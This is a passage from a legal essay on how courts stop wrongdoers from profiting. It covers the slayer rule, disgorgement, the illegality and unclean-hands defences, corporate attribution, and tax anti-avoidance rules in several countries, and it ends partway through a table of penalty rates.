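Courts in Canada and England were stricter. Tarnow (1980), in *Unworthy Heirs*, describes a Canadian case in which an appeal judge thought it absurd that someone who negligently caused a close friend's death should lose a legacy. The Supreme Court of Canada nevertheless held in 1895 that manslaughter was enough to bar a killer from inheriting, and the English Court of Appeal agreed in 1914.

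Someone can also lose an inheritance without a criminal conviction. Many states let a civil court decide whether a person counts as a killer under inheritance law, and the claimants need to show only that the person more likely than not does.

Manslaughter ranges from near-murder to a moment of gross carelessness, so a rule that treats every case alike will sometimes be harsh. Parliament responded with the Forfeiture Act 1982, which lets a court modify the effect of the forfeiture rule if "the justice of the case requires" it. The judge must consider how both the killer and the victim behaved and any other circumstances that seem relevant. Murderers cannot use the Act, and anyone else who has been convicted must apply within three months of the conviction.

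*Challen v Challen* (2020) concerned Sally Challen, who had killed her husband after what her lawyers described as years of coercive control. A jury convicted her of murder, which would have put her outside the Act. After an appeal court quashed that conviction, prosecutors accepted a plea of manslaughter in June 2019, and the sentencing judge released her because she had already served long enough. Judge Paul Matthews then allowed her to inherit, the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys reports. The killing was the same, but she could ask for relief only because her conviction was now for manslaughter rather than murder.

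XXIV Old Buildings (2020), a set of barristers' chambers, discusses *Challen* together with a case in which a woman killed her husband by careless driving on a motorway. The judge in that case held that the forfeiture rule did not apply to her offence.

### The killer's family

Under old English law, a person sentenced to death for treason or felony suffered "corruption of blood" and could neither inherit property nor pass it on. The person's children could not even inherit from a grandparent if they had to trace their claim through the criminal. Tarnow notes that these rules left little need for a separate rule about killers, because the Crown took a convicted felon's property anyway. Parliament abolished the rules in 1870.

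In 1892 the Court of Appeal decided who should receive the money from James Maybrick's life insurance. The policy was for the benefit of his wife Florence, who was in prison for poisoning him. The court held that neither she nor anyone to whom she had transferred her rights could have the money, but that the insurer must still pay it to his estate. Lord Justice Fry explained that the rule excludes the criminal and everyone who claims under her, but not people with independent rights. Innocent relatives are therefore protected only if their own right does not depend on the killer's.

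When someone dies without a will, a living child normally inherits, and grandchildren inherit in their parent's place only if that parent is already dead. A killer who cannot inherit but is still alive therefore prevents his or her own children from inheriting. In the English case *Re DWS*, a man had murdered both his parents. The Court of Appeal held in 2000 that his young son could not inherit from the grandparents, and their property went to more distant relatives.

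Parliament changed this for England and Wales with a 2011 Act. Courts now treat a killer who loses an inheritance as having died immediately before the victim, so the killer's children can take the share they would have had if the killer had died first. The same fiction applies to wills, unless the will shows that the testator wanted something else.

US states differ on whether a killer's children can inherit from the victim in the killer's place. In *Raina Cook, et al. v. Deborah Grierson* (2004), Judge Greene counted 42 states with slayer statutes at the time, of which 27 treated the killer as having died before the victim. Maryland had no such statute. Charles Grierson had stabbed his father to death in 2002, and Charles's three children sought to inherit from their grandfather, who had left no will. Maryland's highest court refused because Charles was still alive, and it held that only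 the legislature could choose to treat him as dead.

Greene denied that this punished the children. If their grandfather had died naturally, Charles would have inherited and they would have received nothing, so the fiction would have left them better off because of the murder. The comparison is accurate, but anyone else who received Charles's share would also gain from the murder. Since someone has to receive it, the comparison is no reason to exclude the children.

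The same court had reached a different result four years earlier, in *Diep v. Rivas*. A man had killed his wife and then himself, and a $150,000 insurance policy listed, in order, the relatives who could receive the money. The court let the killer's brother and sister collect because the policy gave them a claim of their own. It warned that excluding blameless relatives would bring back something like corruption of blood. In Maryland at that time, whether an innocent relative could collect therefore depended more on whether a document named them than on their innocence.

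Rhode Island's highest court went further and excluded children whom the victim had named in her will. Verdict's *Mama's in the Graveyard, Papa's in the Pen* discusses the case. Shelley Tyre drowned while scuba diving with her husband, David Swain. She had left her estate to him or, if he died before her, to his two children from an earlier marriage. A civil jury found that he had killed her and awarded her parents $3.5 million, which he did not pay. The inheritance ruling was based on that verdict. A court in the British Virgin Islands later convicted him of murder, but an appeal court reversed the conviction because of faulty jury instructions.

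The will gave everything to the children if Swain was treated as having died first. The court refused to let them inherit because they might have spent the money on him. It had some evidence for this, since they believed in his innocence and had shown that they were willing to help pay for his defence. But the children had done nothing wrong, and the ruling denied them the whole estate because of what they might do with part of it. Almost any child who stays loyal to a parent could lose an inheritance on that reasoning.

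In the New York case of Brandon Palladino, the killer stood to inherit his victim's estate through his wife. In December 2008 Palladino strangled his mother-in-law, Dianne Edwards, after she came home and found him taking her jewellery. Her will left everything to his wife, Deanna, who died of an accidental overdose 14 months after her mother. Deanna had no will and no children, so Palladino was her heir. He later pleaded guilty to manslaughter.

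In *Matter of Edwards* (2014), Justice Hall held that Palladino, who had killed his mother-in-law, could not take through his wife Deanna's estate what he could not have taken directly. The test was whether the killing had a clear causal link to the benefit. It did, because without the killing Deanna would probably have died before her mother and inherited nothing. Nobody suggested that Palladino had foreseen his wife's death, so a test of purpose would probably have let him inherit.

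The decision did little harm to innocent people. Deanna's creditors could still be paid from the money, and the court barred her husband only from what remained of her mother's property. But it was an easy case, because Edwards's executor had not yet handed over her estate and the money had not mixed with anything else. Palladino's mother, who was administering Deanna's estate, asked what would have happened if Deanna had lived another ten years and put the inheritance into a house. Hall declined to answer, writing that the doctrine "is not amenable to a bright-line rule". The longer innocent people have held a benefit, the harder it is to tell how much of it still comes from the crime.

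### Taking the profit afterwards

The slayer rule normally stops a gain before it reaches the wrongdoer. When the wrongdoer already has the money, a court may order disgorgement of the profit. A simple way to write the calculation is

D = s × (R − E),

where R is the revenue from the activity, E the legitimate expenses of earning it, and s the share of the profit that came from the wrong.

The US Supreme Court's *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) describes an example from Kentucky in 1936. A man ran a cave as a tourist attraction, but about a third of it lay under his neighbour's land. The neighbour could not reach the cave from his own property and had lost nothing. The Kentucky court still ordered the man to hand over a third of his profits. If he had taken $30,000 from visitors and spent $12,000 on running the attraction, he would have owed $6,000.

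Ongkaruck Sripetch promoted the shares of small companies to push up their price and then sold his own. The SEC sought more than $4.1 million from him, and he objected that it had not shown that investors lost money. Justice Neil Gorsuch rejected this argument. He reasoned that when a wrong makes one person richer without making another poorer, a court can't restore both to where they were. It must either take the gain away or let the wrongdoer keep it. Courts of equity have traditionally taken it away, but only if the wrongdoer had invaded somebody's legally protected interests, such as a landowner's right to the ground under his land. Sripetch did not dispute that he had invaded his investors' legally protected interests.

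*Liu v. SEC* (2020) limited recovery to the wrongdoer's net profits, so a wrongdoer can deduct genuine business costs, but not payments that are really part of the scheme. The decision also required the SEC to obtain the money for the victims instead of routinely depositing it with the Treasury. It left open what to do when paying the victims is not feasible.

Six months later Congress gave the SEC an express power to seek disgorgement. The SEC now argues that this power does not require it to link the money to particular victims, a point the justices did not decide in *Sripetch*. Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that defendants should now have a right to a jury. He noted that in 2024 the SEC obtained orders for $6.1 billion and returned only $345 million to victims, which he thought looked like a system of fines. The SEC told the court that it had collected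 less than $6.1 billion but could not say how much, so the two figures exaggerate the share it kept.

English courts can take the profit from a wrong even when the law regards that wrong as slight. *Attorney General v Blake* (2000) concerned George Blake, a British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, escaped from prison and fled to Moscow. A London publisher brought out his autobiography in 1990 and still owed him about £90,000 for it. Blake had broken a promise, made when he joined the service, not to publish official information. By then the information was no longer secret, and the government could not show that the book had caused it any financial loss. The House of Lords, then the highest court, nevertheless held that the government was entitled to a sum equal to what the publisher owed him.

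The wrong in the case was a breach of contract, for which courts normally award only compensation for the other party's loss. Lord Nicholls said that a court could take the wrongdoer's profit in exceptional cases, and that a useful guide was whether the other party had a legitimate interest in preventing the profit-making activity. The government had such an interest in stopping its intelligence officers from selling their stories. An employer has no comparable interest in stopping a former employee from earning more elsewhere, so the employee in Dworkin's example keeps the new salary.

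## Unclean hands and illegality

The slayer rule stops killers from gaining an inheritance, but judges can also refuse to help claimants who have behaved badly and only want their own money back. Under the illegality defence, a claim fails because of its connection with the claimant's own unlawful or seriously immoral conduct. In the UK Supreme Court's *Patel v Mirza* (2016), now the leading English case, Lord Toulson explained that the defence can defeat all sorts of civil claims, including those in contract, property and tort. Unclean hands is a narrower defence from equity, where remedies are discretionary. For example, a judge may refuse an injunction to someone who has acted wrongly in the same matter.

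Neither defence exists for the defendant's sake, but the defendant often benefits. Disgorgement takes a gain away from a wrongdoer, whereas a court that rejects a claim because of the claimant's misconduct lets the defendant keep the money, even if the defendant behaved just as badly.

### Highwaymen and smugglers

John Everet and Joseph Williams were highwaymen who agreed to share what they stole on Hounslow Heath and elsewhere. In 1725 Everet asked a court of equity to make Williams account for the takings. His claim presented the robberies as ordinary trade. According to Mental Floss, Everet's lawyer presumably only wanted to push Williams into a settlement. The court fined the solicitors £50 each and made the man who drafted the claim pay the costs. Williams was hanged in 1727 and Everet in 1730. According to Wikipedia's *Everet v Williams*, no report from the time survives, and most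 accounts depend on an 1893 journal summary based on an 1802 book, so the details are uncertain.

Lord Mansfield gave the illegality defence its classic form in *Holman v Johnson* (1775). A seller had supplied goods at Dunkirk to a buyer he knew meant to smuggle them into England. When the seller sued for the price, the buyer argued that the contract was illegal. Mansfield said that no court would help a man whose claim was founded on "an immoral or an illegal act". But he added, in the report reproduced in Trans-Lex's *Holmann v. Johnson*, that this objection "sounds at all times very ill in the mouth of the defendant". The defence rests on public policy, so the defendant benefits by accident and contrary to the real justice between the two sides.

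The seller won because he had taken no part in the smuggling, although he knew the buyer intended it. Yet in 1866 a coachbuilder who hired out an ornamental carriage to a prostitute could not recover the hire charge, because he knew she wanted it for her work. The only explanation Lord Toulson could suggest for the different outcomes was the type of goods.

### How closely the misconduct must relate to the claim

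In *Keystone Driller Co. v. General Excavator Co.* (1933), the US Supreme Court limited which past misconduct counts as unclean hands. Few people could sue if all of it counted against them. Keystone held patents on digging machines. One of its managers learned that someone else might have used one of the inventions early enough to invalidate its patent, and paid that person to help keep the earlier use quiet. Keystone won a lawsuit over the patent, then relied on that victory when it sought injunctions against other firms.

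The Court refused to help Keystone. It held that misconduct matters only if it has an "immediate and necessary relation" to the remedy the claimant wants. The payment met this test because it had protected the patent that Keystone was trying to enforce. If the manager had cheated a supplier in an unrelated deal, Keystone could still have asked for its injunctions.

English judges have set similar limits on the illegality defence. In a 1957 case described by the UK Supreme Court, a master committed an offence by overloading his ship, and some of the cargo owners refused to pay part of the freight. The overloading had earned the shipowners an extra £2,295, and the fine was £1,200. Mr Justice Devlin made the cargo owners pay because the goods had arrived safely and the shipowners had nothing else to prove. Even if the shipowners paid the fine, they still gained £1,095. But if the judge had treated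 the contract as illegal, they would have lost all their freight, a far heavier penalty than the one Parliament had chosen.

### Patel v Mirza

For about two decades before 2016, the outcome of a claim in England could depend on whether the claimant had to mention their own illegal conduct to prove it. In *Tinsley v Milligan*, two women bought a house together but put it in Tinsley's name to help Milligan make false benefit claims. After they fell out, Tinsley claimed the whole house. The House of Lords decided by three to two that Milligan could keep her half. She could prove her share by showing that she had contributed to the price and that both women had understood the house to be jointly owned, without explaining why only Tinsley's name was on the title.

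If Milligan had been Tinsley's mother, she would have lost. The law presumed that a parent who put property in a child's name meant it as a gift, so she would have had to reveal the fraud to show otherwise. In *Collier v Collier* (2002), a father lost for this reason, though his fraud was not obviously worse than Milligan's. To deceive his creditors, he had leased property to his daughter, who was to hold it for him.

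The UK Supreme Court abandoned this approach in *Patel*. Patel had paid Mirza £620,000 to bet on the share price of the bank RBS, using inside information that Mirza expected to obtain about a government announcement. The announcement never came and Mirza placed no bet, but he did not return the money. The agreement was a conspiracy to commit insider dealing, and Patel had to describe it to explain why Mirza should repay him. All nine judges held that Patel could have his money back.

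Lord Toulson, joined by four other judges, gave two reasons for having an illegality defence. People should not profit from their own wrongdoing, and the law should not contradict itself by giving back under one rule what it takes away under another. He regarded the second as more fundamental. To decide whether allowing a claim would damage the integrity of the legal system in this way, a judge must consider the purpose of the law that the claimant broke and whether refusing the claim would serve that purpose. The judge must also consider any other public policy that a refusal would affect, and whether a refusal would be out of proportion to what the claimant did, since punishment is a matter for the criminal courts.

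Parliament banned insider dealing to stop people from exploiting secret information in the markets. Nobody had done so in this case, so refusing to return Patel's money would have done little for that purpose. A refusal would also have let Mirza keep £620,000 to which he had no right, and Lord Kerr thought that this should count against it. Lord Toulson considered the loss of the whole sum disproportionate when the money had never been used for the illegal plan. He stressed that Patel was trying to undo the arrangement, not to profit from it. Lord Sumption noted that Patel could not have sued Mirza for failing to place the bet, because that would have meant enforcing the illegal agreement.

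Allowing such claims may even discourage some wrongdoing. In 1760 Lord Mansfield let a woman recover money she had illegally paid to obtain her brother's discharge from bankruptcy. He reasoned that people will not accept such payments if they know they may have to return them. In 1925 a court took the opposite view and refused to let a man recover a donation he had made to a charity in return for a promised knighthood, which he never received. Refusing such claims may discourage people from offering bribes, but it makes accepting them safer. Lord Toulson suggested that the public might now find it more repugnant for the recipient to keep a bribe than to return it.

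### Whether the new test is too unpredictable

Lord Sumption agreed that Patel should win but objected to the majority's method. He would have asked only whether the parties could still give back what they had received. On this view, someone who paid a hitman £10,000 could recover it even if the killing took place, because the hitman should never have had the money. Lord Toulson left open the possibility of refusing such a claim.

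Sumption argued that the majority's considerations cannot be measured on a common scale, so the result would depend on a judge's instincts, and "some judges are more censorious than others". He expected much wasteful litigation. He also thought it wrong in principle to make a contractual right depend on whether a judge believes it ought to be enforced.

Lord Toulson replied that the old law was already unpredictable. He knew of no evidence that more flexible approaches had caused serious problems abroad, and he thought people planning something unlawful needed certainty less than people doing lawful business. *Tinsley* and *Collier* support him on the old law, since a definite rule is of little use if the outcome depends on whether the other owner is a friend or a daughter.

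His point about people planning something unlawful is weaker, because the defence can also apply to people who do not realise that they are breaking the law. ParkingEye, which managed car parks for the supermarket chain Somerfield, had planned from the outset to send customers demand letters containing some inaccurate statements. It would have changed the letters if it had known they were legally objectionable. After Somerfield broke the contract, it argued that because of those letters it owed ParkingEye nothing. ParkingEye was awarded £350,000 and kept it on appeal, but a business in its position needs to know whether it can enforce its contracts as much as any other business does.

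### A claimant who was not criminally responsible

Courts have since applied the *Patel* test to negligence claims. In 2020 the Supreme Court let a woman who had taken part in a mortgage fraud sue the solicitors who failed to register her ownership of the property. In the same year it rejected a claim by Ms Henderson, who had killed her mother during a psychotic episode while an NHS trust was responsible for her care. The trust admitted negligence, but she had pleaded guilty to manslaughter. Her claim included the share of her mother's estate that she had lost under the forfeiture rule because of the killing.

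In *Lewis-Ranwell v G4S Health Services (UK) Ltd and others* (2026), the UK Supreme Court extended the illegality defence to a claimant who was not criminally responsible. Alexander Lewis-Ranwell, who has schizophrenia, killed three elderly men in Exeter in February 2019 under the delusion that they were paedophiles. The police had released him on bail earlier that day, for the second time in two days. A jury found him not guilty of murder by reason of insanity. He then sued the police and three bodies responsible for health and social care services, alleging that they should have arranged proper assessment and treatment. He sought compensation for his detention and lost earnings, among other things, and an indemnity against claims by the victims' families.

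All five judges held that illegality barred the negligence claims against the three health and care bodies, even if the claimant's allegations were true. A criminal court had ordered his detention to protect the public, so they thought it would be inconsistent for a civil court to compensate him for it. He was also still liable to his victims' estates, because insanity is no defence to a civil claim for battery, and the judges would not let him pass that liability on.

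A majority of the Court of Appeal had decided the other way. Lord Justice Underhill thought that humane and fair-minded people would see Lewis-Ranwell as a victim too, as the jury apparently had. The jurors had sent the trial judge a note saying they were concerned about psychiatric services in Devon. The Supreme Court replied that even fair-minded people would be surprised and concerned if Lewis-Ranwell could claim for the consequences of the killings. Judges can disagree about what the public would think, so the argument from consistency is a firmer basis for the decision. Under that argument, a claimant may lose because of something they did even if they were not to blame for it.

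### Whose wrongdoing counts as the company's

Lewis-Ranwell had committed the acts himself, but a company can act only through people. If its controller has broken the law, judges must decide whether to attribute the wrong to the company, treating it as the company's own. If they always did, a dishonest owner could rob the company and then defeat its claim against him by pointing to his own dishonesty.

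In *Stone & Rolls v Moore Stephens* (2009), the House of Lords came close to accepting that result for companies with a single dishonest owner. Mr Stojevic had used his company to defraud a bank. After the company failed, its liquidators, who collect an insolvent company's assets for its creditors, sued the auditors for not detecting the fraud. A majority held that Stojevic's fraud counted as the company's and that illegality defeated the claim. The majority judges gave different reasons, and one of them, Lord Walker, later withdrew part of his.

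In the UK Supreme Court case *Jetivia SA and another v Bilta (UK) Limited (in liquidation) and others* (2015), Bilta's liquidators sued the company's two directors, the Swiss company Jetivia and Jetivia's chief executive over an alleged fraud. One of the directors was Bilta's only shareholder. According to the liquidators, the directors had Bilta buy carbon credits abroad without paying VAT and resell them in Britain with VAT added. Bilta owed that VAT to the tax authority but sent the proceeds to Jetivia and other offshore firms, which left it with a tax debt of more than £38 million that it could not pay. Jetivia and its chief executive argued that the directors' fraud was Bilta's own, so illegality barred Bilta's claim.

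All seven judges rejected the argument. Directors who wrong their company cannot attribute that wrongdoing to it to defeat a claim by its liquidator, even if they were its only directors and shareholders. Solicitors Journal's *Supreme Court rules on corporate attribution and directors' duties* notes that people who helped the directors cannot do so either. Lords Toulson and Hodge pointed out that the defence would make the directors' statutory duty to consider creditors' interests meaningless.

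Lord Neuberger, agreeing with Lord Mance, said that attribution depends on the nature and context of the particular claim. The same fraud might count as Bilta's own if an outsider it had cheated sued Bilta, but not when Bilta sued the people who had ruined it. He said that *Stone & Rolls* should be marked "not to be looked at again", apart from a few limited points. One was that a controller's fraud does not defeat the company's claim against an outsider if the company has innocent shareholders. If it has none, the illegality defence might still sometimes succeed, and he left open whether it could protect the auditors of a company that was already close to insolvency.

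The Supreme Court went further in *Singularis v Daiwa* (2019), where an investment bank had negligently paid out a company's money on the instructions of the company's sole shareholder, who was stealing it. The court refused to treat his fraud as the company's and held that even a company with one dominant owner does not automatically take on that owner's wrongdoing. Lady Hale said that *Stone & Rolls* could finally be laid to rest.

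A person created and solely controlled by someone else is therefore not always tainted by the controller's wrong. The judges reached this result by relying on the company's separate personality, because the company could have a claim against its owner only if the two were different persons. It also matters who would receive the damages. Damages paid to Bilta would go to its creditors, chiefly the tax authority, whereas damages paid to a solvent company would increase the value of its owner's shares. If that owner had committed the fraud, allowing the claim could let him profit from it.

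## Tax rules against artificial arrangements

Bilta's liquidators alleged a fraud, but people can also use a company they control to pay less tax without breaking any law. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned an American company, United Mortgage, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities that could be sold at a large profit. If United Mortgage had sold the shares and paid her the proceeds as a dividend, it would have owed tax on the gain and she would have owed tax on the dividend.

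On 18 September Gregory set up a company called Averill. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its own shares to Gregory. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, received its only asset, the Monitor shares, and immediately sold them for $133,333.33. Under American law, shareholders paid no tax when they received shares in a "reorganization", which the statute defined to include a transfer of assets to a company that the same shareholders controlled. Gregory therefore reported no dividend, only a capital gain of $76,007.88, the sale price minus a cost of $57,325.45.

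The Board of Tax Appeals agreed with Gregory because every step had really taken place. The tax commissioner appealed, and Judge Learned Hand reversed the decision in *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934). He accepted that people may arrange their affairs to minimize their taxes, and wrote that "there is not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes". But he argued that a sentence can mean more than its separate words, as a melody is more than its notes. Congress had created the exemption so that tax would not discourage ordinary business changes such as mergers, and Gregory never intended Averill to do any business.

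The US Supreme Court upheld Hand's decision in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Justice George Sutherland put Gregory's motive aside and considered whether she had done "the thing which the statute intended". Although the transfer met every term of the definition, he concluded that it had not reorganised any business, because Averill had done nothing except pass the shares to her.

Judge Earl had also relied on the legislature's purpose in *Riggs*, but he was dealing with a murderer. Gregory had committed no wrong, and the judges simply refused her the exemption. The commissioner had treated Averill's creation and winding up as nullities, but Hand thought that Averill was a real legal person and that Gregory had owned its shares. On his reasoning, a court can accept that a manufactured claimant is genuine and still refuse its creator the tax relief.

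### Economic substance in the United States

American judges developed *Gregory* into the economic substance doctrine, under which a taxpayer cannot keep a tax saving from a transaction that achieves nothing else. They disagreed about how much a taxpayer had to show, and Congress settled part of the disagreement by adding section 7701(o) to the tax code in the *Health Care and Education Reconciliation Act of 2010*. A transaction now has economic substance only if, apart from federal income tax effects, it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it. The New York State Bar Association Tax Section's *Report on Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine* (2011) calls this test conjunctive, meaning that a taxpayer who fails either part loses. Taxpayers who rely on an expected profit must show that, after deducting fees, it is substantial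 compared with the tax saving.

Judges apply the test only to transactions to which the doctrine is "relevant". Section 7701(o) requires them to decide relevance as if Congress had never enacted the section, but earlier judges had not treated relevance as a separate question. The Liberty Global litigation is about what "relevant" means.

Liberty Global, an American telecommunications company with a British parent, planned to sell its majority stake in the Belgian company Telenet to that parent at a taxable gain of $2.4 billion. American law treats such a gain as a dividend up to the amount of the foreign company's earnings, and the seller can deduct the dividend. So the more earnings Telenet had, the less tax Liberty Global would pay. In December 2018 the group used internal certificates and debts to give Telenet $4.8 billion of earnings on paper. Those earnings would themselves have been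 taxed only if an American shareholder still owned Telenet on the last day of the tax year, and Liberty Global sold its stake on 28 December. The plan, called Project Soy, went through sixteen versions and took four days to carry out.

The Treasury tried to close the gap with a retroactive regulation, but a district judge held it invalid because the Treasury had not consulted the public first. Liberty Global claimed a refund of nearly $110 million. For purposes of the appeal, the government did not dispute that Project Soy followed the wording of the code. The company admitted that the three steps that produced the earnings did not meaningfully change its position and had no substantial purpose apart from tax. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant.

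In April 2026, the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, ruled against the company by two votes to one in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026). Judge Murphy held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the tax code mechanically to obtain a benefit that Congress did not intend. The company had not claimed that Congress intended this benefit, but it argued that some of the steps, such as forming a company, were basic business choices to which the doctrine could not apply. Murphy assessed the plan as a whole, because otherwise planners could protect any scheme by including a few ordinary steps.

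Judge Eid, who dissented, thought the majority had given the government "a blank check". In her view, the doctrine is relevant only if the tax provision depends on economic reality or motive, as provisions about a "loss" or an "owner" do. She relied on a 1991 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed a lender to deduct losses on mortgages it had exchanged. The lender made the exchange to generate the losses, but they were real. She also pointed out that Congress often wants people to act for tax reasons, as when it offers clean energy credits.

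Murphy's approach can protect those credits, because Congress intended them. Its weakness is that judges must work out what Congress intended even when legislators may never have considered the question. This was not a problem in Liberty Global's case, because the company gave no reason why anyone would have wanted to exempt its $2.4 billion.

The full Tenth Circuit voted 9–3 against rehearing the case on 17 August 2026, according to Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit rejects invitation for full-court review of tax-avoidance case* (2026). In her dissent, Eid cited *Patel v. Commissioner*, a 2025 case unrelated to *Patel v Mirza*, in which the US Tax Court held that relevance is a separate question from the two-part test. American courts therefore agree on the test but not on when to use it.

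### General anti-avoidance rules

Other countries have given their tax authorities a general anti-avoidance rule, a statute that lets officials cancel a tax advantage even if no specific provision prevents it. Britain did not enact one until the Finance Act 2013. In 1935, a few months after *Gregory*, the House of Lords let the Duke of Westminster deduct what were in effect his gardener's wages because he had promised them as an annuity. British judges later paid more attention to the purpose of tax statutes.

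Under the British rule, officials first identify a tax advantage, then consider whether it would be reasonable to conclude that obtaining it was the main purpose, or one of the main purposes, of the arrangements. Many sensible business decisions would meet that description, so the arrangements must also be abusive, meaning that entering into them "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax provisions concerned. Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. The taxpayer wins if informed people could reasonably disagree about whether the conduct was reasonable, even if the judge finds it unreasonable.

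The Act lists factors in deciding whether arrangements are abusive: whether the results fit the principles and policy of the provisions, whether the steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law. HMRC has the burden of proof. If it succeeds, it must adjust the tax in a way that is just and reasonable.

Canadian courts decide whether there was a tax benefit, whether it came from an "avoidance transaction", and whether that transaction misused or abused the tax provisions. Before 2024, a transaction was not an avoidance transaction if the taxpayer undertook it primarily for genuine non-tax purposes. Under amendments that Parliament passed in June 2024, it is an avoidance transaction if obtaining the tax benefit was one of its main purposes. Courts must also now treat a significant lack of economic substance as an important sign of abuse.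 One indication that a transaction lacks substance is that its expected tax benefit exceeded its expected non-tax return. The Canadian rule still differs from the American test because a taxpayer can rebut this sign of abuse by showing that the result fits the purpose of the provisions.

In Australia, the tax authority must identify a scheme and a tax benefit, and can cancel the benefit if obtaining it was the dominant purpose of someone who took part. A court infers that purpose from eight matters listed in the statute, including how the parties carried out the scheme, how its form differed from its substance, when it took place, and how it changed their finances. The taxpayer's private thoughts are irrelevant. In the British welfare benefit cases, by contrast, Commissioner Howell had to consider what a particular man intended when he spent his inheritance.

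Whether a tax benefit exists can be hard to establish, because it depends on what the taxpayer would otherwise have done. In the High Court of Australia's *Commissioner of Taxation v PepsiCo Inc* (2025), PepsiCo and another American company in its group had agreements with Schweppes Australia, which bottled and sold their drinks. Schweppes bought concentrate from a PepsiCo subsidiary in Australia. It could use the group's trademarks, and the agreements required no royalty for them. The tax authority argued that part of the concentrate's price was really a royalty, on which the American companies owed withholding tax. Alternatively, it claimed a diverted profits tax, which is in the same part of the statute as the general rule but applies even if the tax benefit was only one of the principal purposes.

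The authority won at first and lost on both appeals. The High Court held that Schweppes had paid only for concentrate, and that neither American company had obtained a tax benefit in connection with a scheme. That was enough to defeat the diverted profits claim, whatever the companies' purposes were. The court divided four to three, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *High Court delivers sweet victory to brand owners in PepsiCo royalty fight*. The decision suggests that a general rule is weakest against a bargain between unrelated businesses. Schweppes had no obvious reason to help PepsiCo disguise a payment, whereas Project Soy took place entirely within one group.

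### The principal purpose test in tax treaties

Two countries often sign a treaty to avoid taxing the same income twice. An investor from a third country may try to benefit from the treaty by setting up a company, known as a conduit, in one of the two countries and investing in the other through it. One response is the principal purpose test, which many countries have added to their treaties through a multilateral convention signed in 2017.

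The principal purpose test has two stages. The tax authority may refuse a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude, from all the relevant facts, that obtaining it was "one of the principal purposes" of an arrangement that led to it. The taxpayer can still keep the benefit by establishing that this would be "in accordance with the object and purpose" of the relevant treaty provisions. Without this exception, the test could deter investments that the treaty was meant to encourage. The OECD, the intergovernmental body whose model treaty contains the test, gives the example of a manufacturer that wants to build a plant abroad and is considering three similar countries. It chooses the only one with a tax treaty with its home country. The manufacturer keeps the benefit because its main aims are to expand and reduce its costs, and because countries sign such treaties partly to attract investment.

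In January 2026, India's Supreme Court applied the country's own general anti-avoidance rule, rather than the principal purpose test, to a treaty structure. Tiger Global, an American investment firm, had invested in the Indian online retailer Flipkart through companies in Mauritius. In 2018 those companies sold shares in Flipkart's Singapore parent for $1.6 billion as part of Walmart's takeover. They claimed exemption from Indian tax under the treaty with Mauritius, which protected gains on shares acquired before April 2017.

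India Briefing's *Tiger Global-Flipkart Tax Dispute* reports that India's Authority for Advance Rulings declined to give Tiger Global a favourable ruling in 2020, the Delhi High Court found for the company in 2024, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision because the Mauritian companies lacked genuine commercial substance. Those companies had Mauritian tax residence certificates, but EY (2026) advises clients that such certificates no longer guarantee treaty benefits. KPMG's *Supreme Court applies GAAR to pre-2017 tax avoidance arrangement* (2026) explains that the court applied the anti-avoidance rule to a pre-2017 arrangement because the transfer took place after 1 April 2017.

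Rathore (2026), in *Supreme Court Holds Tiger Global's $1.6 Billion Flipkart Stake Sale Taxable*, notes that the judges found tax avoidance only on a preliminary assessment. The case is therefore better evidence of how readily an Indian court will look behind a certificate than of how much business a Mauritian company needs to do. Under the principal purpose test, Tiger Global could also have argued that the two governments had deliberately protected older investments, but it would then have had to show that the governments meant to protect companies with so little substance.

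### One transaction under each rule

A hypothetical company buys a bond for 100 and expects to sell it for 101 a year later. It holds the bond through an unusual structure that, because of a gap in the law, creates a paper loss and reduces the company's tax bill by 50. The company could have earned more than 1 by leaving the money in a bank.

An American court that thought the doctrine relevant would first ask whether the deal changed the company's economic position. The company could argue that it held a real bond and might have made or lost money on it, but the expected profit is only 2% of the tax saving, which is hardly substantial, and an adviser's fee of 2 would turn it into a loss. The company would have similar trouble showing a substantial purpose apart from tax. It would lose the 50 and owe a penalty.

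In Britain, HMRC could easily show that a tax advantage was one of the main purposes. To show that the deal was abusive, it could point to the unusual structure, the gap in the law, and the difference between the loss on paper and the company's actual result. The Act lists a tax loss much greater than the economic loss as a possible sign of abuse. The company would probably lose, unless HMRC had accepted similar deals before. A Canadian court would find that the expected tax benefit of 50 far exceeded the expected return of 1, and would then check whether the relief was meant for such cases. An Australian court would probably infer that the dominant purpose was to save tax, because the deal made so little sense otherwise.

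The principal purpose test applies only to treaty benefits, so suppose the 50 is a tax the bond issuer's country would have charged. The company avoids it by buying the bond through a new subsidiary in a treaty country. The subsidiary has no staff and passes on everything it receives. The tax authority could reasonably conclude that obtaining the treaty benefit was a principal purpose of the arrangement. The company would then have to show that the treaty was meant to help investors from elsewhere who set up a subsidiary for a single purchase, and it would probably fail.

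The numbers would be the same if the company instead spent 100 on a wind farm, expected to get 101 back, and received a tax credit of 50 that the legislature created to encourage wind farms. An American judge who applied the two-part test without considering its relevance might deny the company a credit that Congress wanted it to claim. Judge Murphy would allow the credit because Congress intended the benefit, and the British rule would too because the outcome fits the policy of the relief. The ratio of profit to tax saving is therefore useful evidence that a deal is artificial, but a court cannot decide the matter without also knowing what the relief is for.

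### Penalties for failed schemes

Gregory had to pay the tax she had tried to avoid. Because officials do not catch every scheme, several countries now add a penalty. In the United States, the penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax that results from a transaction without economic substance, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the transaction. Chip explains in *The Economic Substance Doctrine* that the penalty applies even if a professional adviser gave an opinion in the taxpayer's favour.

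Let S be the tax saving, r the penalty rate, and q the chance that officials find the scheme and defeat it in court. Ignoring fees and interest, the expected gain is

(1 − q) × S − q × r × S,

which falls to zero when q = 1 ÷ (1 + r). The following table applies this to the saving of 50.

| Rule | Penalty rate | Penalty on 50 | Chance of defeat at which the scheme stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
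| Tax repaid, no penalty | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| United States, disclosed | 20% | 10 | 83% |
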